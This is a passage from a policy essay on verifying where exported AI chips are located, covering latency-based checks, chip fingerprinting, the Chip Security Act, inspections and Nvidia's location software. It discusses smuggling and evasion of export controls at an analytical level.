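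Now suppose the answer takes 25 milliseconds. The chip could then be up to 2,500 km from the server, a range that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Hainan. It may have gone to China, or Maya may have a slow connection. A short delay proves that a chip is near a server, but a long one does not prove that it is far away. A rule based on this method therefore has to require the owner to show that the chip is where it should be, because if BIS had to prove that the chip had left, Maya could defeat the rule by slowing down her network.

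Using more servers narrows down the chip's location, since the chip must be inside every server's circle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes using past measurements to estimate the chip's most likely location from its delays to several servers. This method can be more precise but is easier to fool. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could shorten the delay with an unusually fast private fibre line. If the estimate assumes ordinary internet delays, such a line could make the chip look closer to a server than it is, though it could not beat the strict limit based on the speed of light.

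Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two neighbouring data centres, and it may be too coarse for a site near a border. Small variations in signal delay affect the accuracy because a signal in fibre travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond.

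The method also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and every check will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. The method does not work during shipping or storage either, because a chip can respond only when it is switched on and connected to a network.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Engineers have built a rudimentary version of the method for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia has developed its own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the approach as highly feasible but relatively imprecise, and estimated it would take two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald now list it among measures that could be ready in about one year. Nvidia's progress supports the shorter estimate.

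*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test that measured delays between a rented cloud chip and 30 computers at known places. The tightest limit put the chip within 3,168 km of one of them, a circle with more than three times the area of China. Together, the measurements ruled out nine of 11 false locations around the world and correctly accepted the true site. This would catch someone who claimed that a chip in Asia was in Europe, but perhaps not someone who had moved it to the next country. Computers close to the data centre would give a much tighter limit.

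Other research deals with the chip's identity, because an owner who copied the secret key could move the real chip to China and leave a decoy in Malaysia to answer the challenges. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design its key storage to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access. A well-equipped laboratory might extract the key with an ion beam or a laser microscope. The broadcast flag's robustness rules were designed for attackers with soldering irons, but a chip smuggler may have a government's help.

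Tee and Happel proposed identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the parts reach the counter depends on the chip and on a starting number, called a seed, and serves as a fingerprint. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before sale, and the server would later request the fingerprint for a seed it had not used before.

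Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, with two seeds and ten runs for each. A single new run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised accuracy to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval extending down to 98.5%. The result is promising, but the sample is too small to show that the method is ready, because an error rate of 1.5% would mean 1,500 mistakes in one round of checks on 100,000 chips. They also want to test whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature.

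The program's running time may be a bigger problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a smuggler who finished it 1% sooner would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km and back. Tee and Happel acknowledge that a faster or simulated version of the program would defeat the check. A signature is better for measuring distance because it is much quicker to produce, but a fingerprint may be harder to copy.

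### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act (S. 1705) in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the House version, H.R. 3447.

The bill identifies the advanced chips and computing products it covers by their classification numbers on the export control list, according to PolicySoup's *Chip Security Act*. BIS maintains that list and can revise it as chips change, so this definition should last longer than the one for digital audio recorders. The requirement applies before a company exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country, but not to chips that stay in the United States.

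The Commerce Department would have 180 days from enactment to impose the requirement, which is very short for a change to hardware. Even for the Macrovision requirement, Congress gave most manufacturers 18 months. A software update for chips that already contain a secret key would be much easier to deliver within 180 days.

The text published by the U.S. Congress requires covered products to be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification". The House China Select Committee published the same wording for the House bill, which calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. The bill does not name a technology, so the department could choose delay measurement or another method. The phrase "feasible and appropriate" also lets the department decide how well location verification must resist tampering.

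**Duty to report.** According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a company with an export licence would have to tell the head of BIS promptly if it had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. On its own, this duty could give companies a reason not to look for problems. BIS guidance already forbids exporters from avoiding information about suspicious customers, and regular location checks would make it harder for companies to remain ignorant.

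The Commerce and Defense departments would spend a year studying additional controls, and Commerce could then require some of them, such as tamper detection. Opponents worry more about this provision than about the location check because it could lead to controls on what a chip does.

Later versions gave companies more ways to comply. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would have accepted regular audits at the customer's site, or certificates from American companies that kept continuous and secure control of their chips. It also listed delay checks using a landmark server and allowed for other methods. In August, Huizenga filed a version with the House Rules Committee that extended the deadline to one year and required a mechanism that "permits location verification" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

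The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued the United States needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Huizenga said the bill supported the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The plan, published in July 2025, had recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips.

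By November, the draft allowed data centre inspections, company statements or delay checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The 2025 text was a technical mandate because it required a function in the chip. Under the later draft, the Commerce Department could accept inspections instead, so a company could lawfully export a chip with no location function.

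Congressional leaders agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December 2026. He had not previously signalled support for the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, Faisal reported that leaders expected to release the defence bill within days. In early December, the Chip Security Act was therefore close to passing, but its wording could still change.

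Leaders planned to add two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, which a location check cannot detect. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026) would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

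### Inspections and other alternatives

If the final law lets the Commerce Department choose, the department will have to compare location functions with older methods. Avellar and Grunewald rated six methods.

| Method | How established it is | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Low |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | High |
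| Inspection through fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Moderate, during setup |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Moderate |
| Random requests to return a chip | New | High | Moderate |
| Delay measurement | New | High | Low |

Inspectors can visit a data centre to count the chips and read their serial numbers, but this takes a lot of staff time, and BIS has a small budget. The administration has asked for $450 million for the whole agency for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still not be enough.

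Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. In 2026, prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, to replace real servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly pretended to be an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A replica cannot sign a cryptographic challenge, so asking a sample of the chips to sign one would have exposed the substitution.

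Under a return request, BIS would choose a chip at random by its serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or consulate, which would leave little time to bring back a smuggled chip. Fist and Grunewald had discussed the idea in an earlier paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Owners would lose some computing time, but they already remove broken chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 advanced chips each year.

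Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining continuous delay checks with inspections when something looks wrong. Their high rating for delay measurement seems generous for a system with few servers, given the 3,168 km limit in the June 2026 test, but the dense server networks they propose near countries with a high risk of smuggling would address this. They estimate that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and that developing the chip software would cost less than $1 million.

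The proposals draw on precedents from nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses cameras in tamper-evident cases to watch nuclear material, and United Nations inspectors placed remote-controlled cameras at missile test sites in Iraq. Before that, the agency had concentrated on sites Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. Chip inspectors could make the same mistake if they checked only the data centres on their list. Because these precedents involve states with a strong reason to cheat, they resemble chip smuggling in some ways more than copy controls in home recorders do. But the nuclear inspectors checked a small number of facilities, whereas a chip law would cover a mass-produced product that private companies buy and resell.

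Supporters of verification such as Avellar and Grunewald suggest that countries could also use the same methods to check compliance with a future treaty on AI, a subject that Baker and colleagues examined in a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND. Under such a treaty, a foreign government might agree to the checks, which would make data centres there much more likely to cooperate.

### Whether the Commerce Department could act without a new law

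The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of controlled goods and attach conditions to them. Avellar and Grunewald treat location checks as a condition BIS could place on exports. BIS already imposes similar conditions on foreign data centres that it has approved in advance as "validated end users", which must keep inventories of their chips and report to the agency twice a year.

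A licence condition is probably the safest option legally, because the department can refuse the licence altogether. But it applies only to sales that need a licence, so smugglers have a reason to buy in countries where buyers can receive chips without one. The department could instead ban the export of any listed chip that lacks location verification. Alternatively, it could offer faster approval to companies that include the function, which would encourage manufacturers to add it without requiring them to.

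Opponents of a general rule could cite *American Library Association v. FCC*, the broadcast flag ruling, but the Commerce Department's position looks stronger than the FCC's was. Congress has put the department in charge of deciding where controlled chips may go, and evidence of where they went is closely connected to that task. The department's argument would be much weaker for a rule requiring location verification in chips sold within the United States, because the 2018 Act deals with exports. Manufacturers might still put the function in every chip to avoid making two versions.

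After *Loper Bright*, the department could not count on judges to defer to its reading of the 2018 Act. But Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the general laws on public comments and judicial review. A chip manufacturer could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers, but would have fewer grounds to sue than the libraries had against the FCC. The exemption would also let the department adopt a poorly designed requirement without first answering objections, which the FCC had to do.

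The department's power over remote access is less certain, because renting a chip over the internet does not move it across a border and so fits less easily into a law about exports. In 2026 the department issued new rules on cloud access to chips, which affect companies in Malaysia and Singapore, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia supports legislation to give those rules "statutory authorization", which suggests that their legal basis could be challenged.

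The Chip Security Act would remove much of the doubt about location verification and oblige the department to act. A licence condition that the department chose to impose could disappear under a new administration or in a trade deal with China, but a statutory duty would remain unless Congress repealed it.

### Nvidia and China

In August 2025, Nvidia publicly opposed proposals to put remote shut-off controls, or kill switches, in exported chips. Nvidia wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way into a chip.

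China had raised a similar concern on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Vietnam Star reported that Chinese officials also warned the company against adding tracking features. Their security concern was plausible, since no government wants a foreign rival to be able to locate its computers or turn them off. The accusation was also useful to them even if they did not believe it, because it pressured Nvidia to resist the American bill and gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips.

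Nvidia then introduced optional location software called Fleet Intelligence. It estimates where a chip is from data about the server and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where those chips are, but smugglers will not install it because it is optional.

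On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. The software already covered more than 100,000 data centre chips. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia had not given a start date or explained what would happen to customers that refused. The software relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

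The new requirement resembles the private licences for encrypted television in that Nvidia controls something its customers need and can refuse to sell them more chips. But a reseller who obtains chips through several intermediaries may have no contract with Nvidia, and the company can relax its policy at any time.

Nvidia's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, described the bill's tracking requirements in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who co-leads the House bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They had not put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Foster's account is easy to believe because the company now runs a version of the technology on more than 100,000 chips. That does not show that every manufacturer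 could meet a 180-day deadline, or that the system would stop a determined smuggler.

### Security and lost sales

*Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, argues that mandatory location verification would make American chips less secure and harm allied countries that depend on them. Any new software and network connection gives attackers another possible target. A database of chip locations would also be valuable to spies and saboteurs.

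Supporters can answer that a delay check only requires the chip to sign a number, using a key that recent chips already contain, and send it back. The server does not need to read the customer's data or send the chip any commands. Avellar and Grunewald propose limiting the location software's connection to the rest of the chip. A careful manufacturer could probably keep the added risk small, and Nvidia evidently considers its own software safe enough to require.

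The objection is much stronger for a chip that restricts itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* mentions chips that would determine their own location and limit their operation in countries under export controls. An attacker who could falsify the location might disable a hospital's or a bank's computers. The location requirement does not call for such controls, but the clause on further mechanisms allows the Commerce Department to consider them. Congress could reassure customers by ruling out remote shutdown in the text, much as it used encoding rules to limit the Macrovision copy control.

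Nvidia could also lose sales if foreign customers distrust chips that report to an American company or agency. Chinese buyers are the most likely to react this way, but Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China, and the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of its best chips there. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. The greater commercial risk is in countries such as Malaysia, where buyers might prefer chips without tracking if a competitor offered good ones.

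Location checks could also make some sales easier. A commentator quoted by Vietnam Star suggested that companies affected by export controls could use Nvidia's software to prove that their chips were still in approved places. BIS might then approve exports that it would otherwise refuse. The direct cost is small for Nvidia. Even the highest estimate for the server network, $12.5 million a year, is about half of 1% of Nvidia's Chinese revenue in that one quarter. The cost would be a greater burden for a small chip company, unless manufacturers shared the servers.

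### False alarms and chips already sold

A chip can fail a location check even when its owner is honest. A cable fault can delay the chip's response, a data centre can lose its connection, and some customers keep their computers off the internet for security. Chips also break, and at the replacement rate of the American supercomputing centre, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 450 a year to ordinary faults. Owners could document that many replacements, but an automatic penalty for every chip that stopped responding would punish many people who had done nothing wrong.

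The simplest remedy is to repeat the test and keep the shortest delay. Congestion can only add to the delay, so one quick answer is enough to show that the chip is nearby. If a chip fails repeatedly, BIS can ask for a video tour or send an inspector. Avellar and Grunewald describe their methods as ways to detect possible violations, with an investigation before any punishment. This protects honest owners, but BIS needs enough staff to follow up on failed tests. If it ignores most of them, smugglers will soon learn that their chips can stop responding without consequences.

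Location checks are harder to add to older chips. The H100 prototype suggests that a software update could add them to some chips already in use, but someone has to install the update, and an owner might go back to the old software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that the H100's protection against reinstalling old software was probably not secure enough, so reliable control might require new chips.

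The bill as introduced would nominally cover some older chips, because it also applies to re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. If Maya sold her used chips to another Malaysian company, the chips would first need location verification. An honest seller could add it with an update, if one existed, but a smuggler would not report the sale.

AI companies will gradually retire chips without location checks as they replace them with faster ones. In the meantime, the older chips could become more valuable to smugglers, as older scanners did to people who wanted to listen to phone calls. BIS could reduce this risk by requiring owners to register the advanced chips they already have, so that inspectors would at least know how many should be in each data centre.
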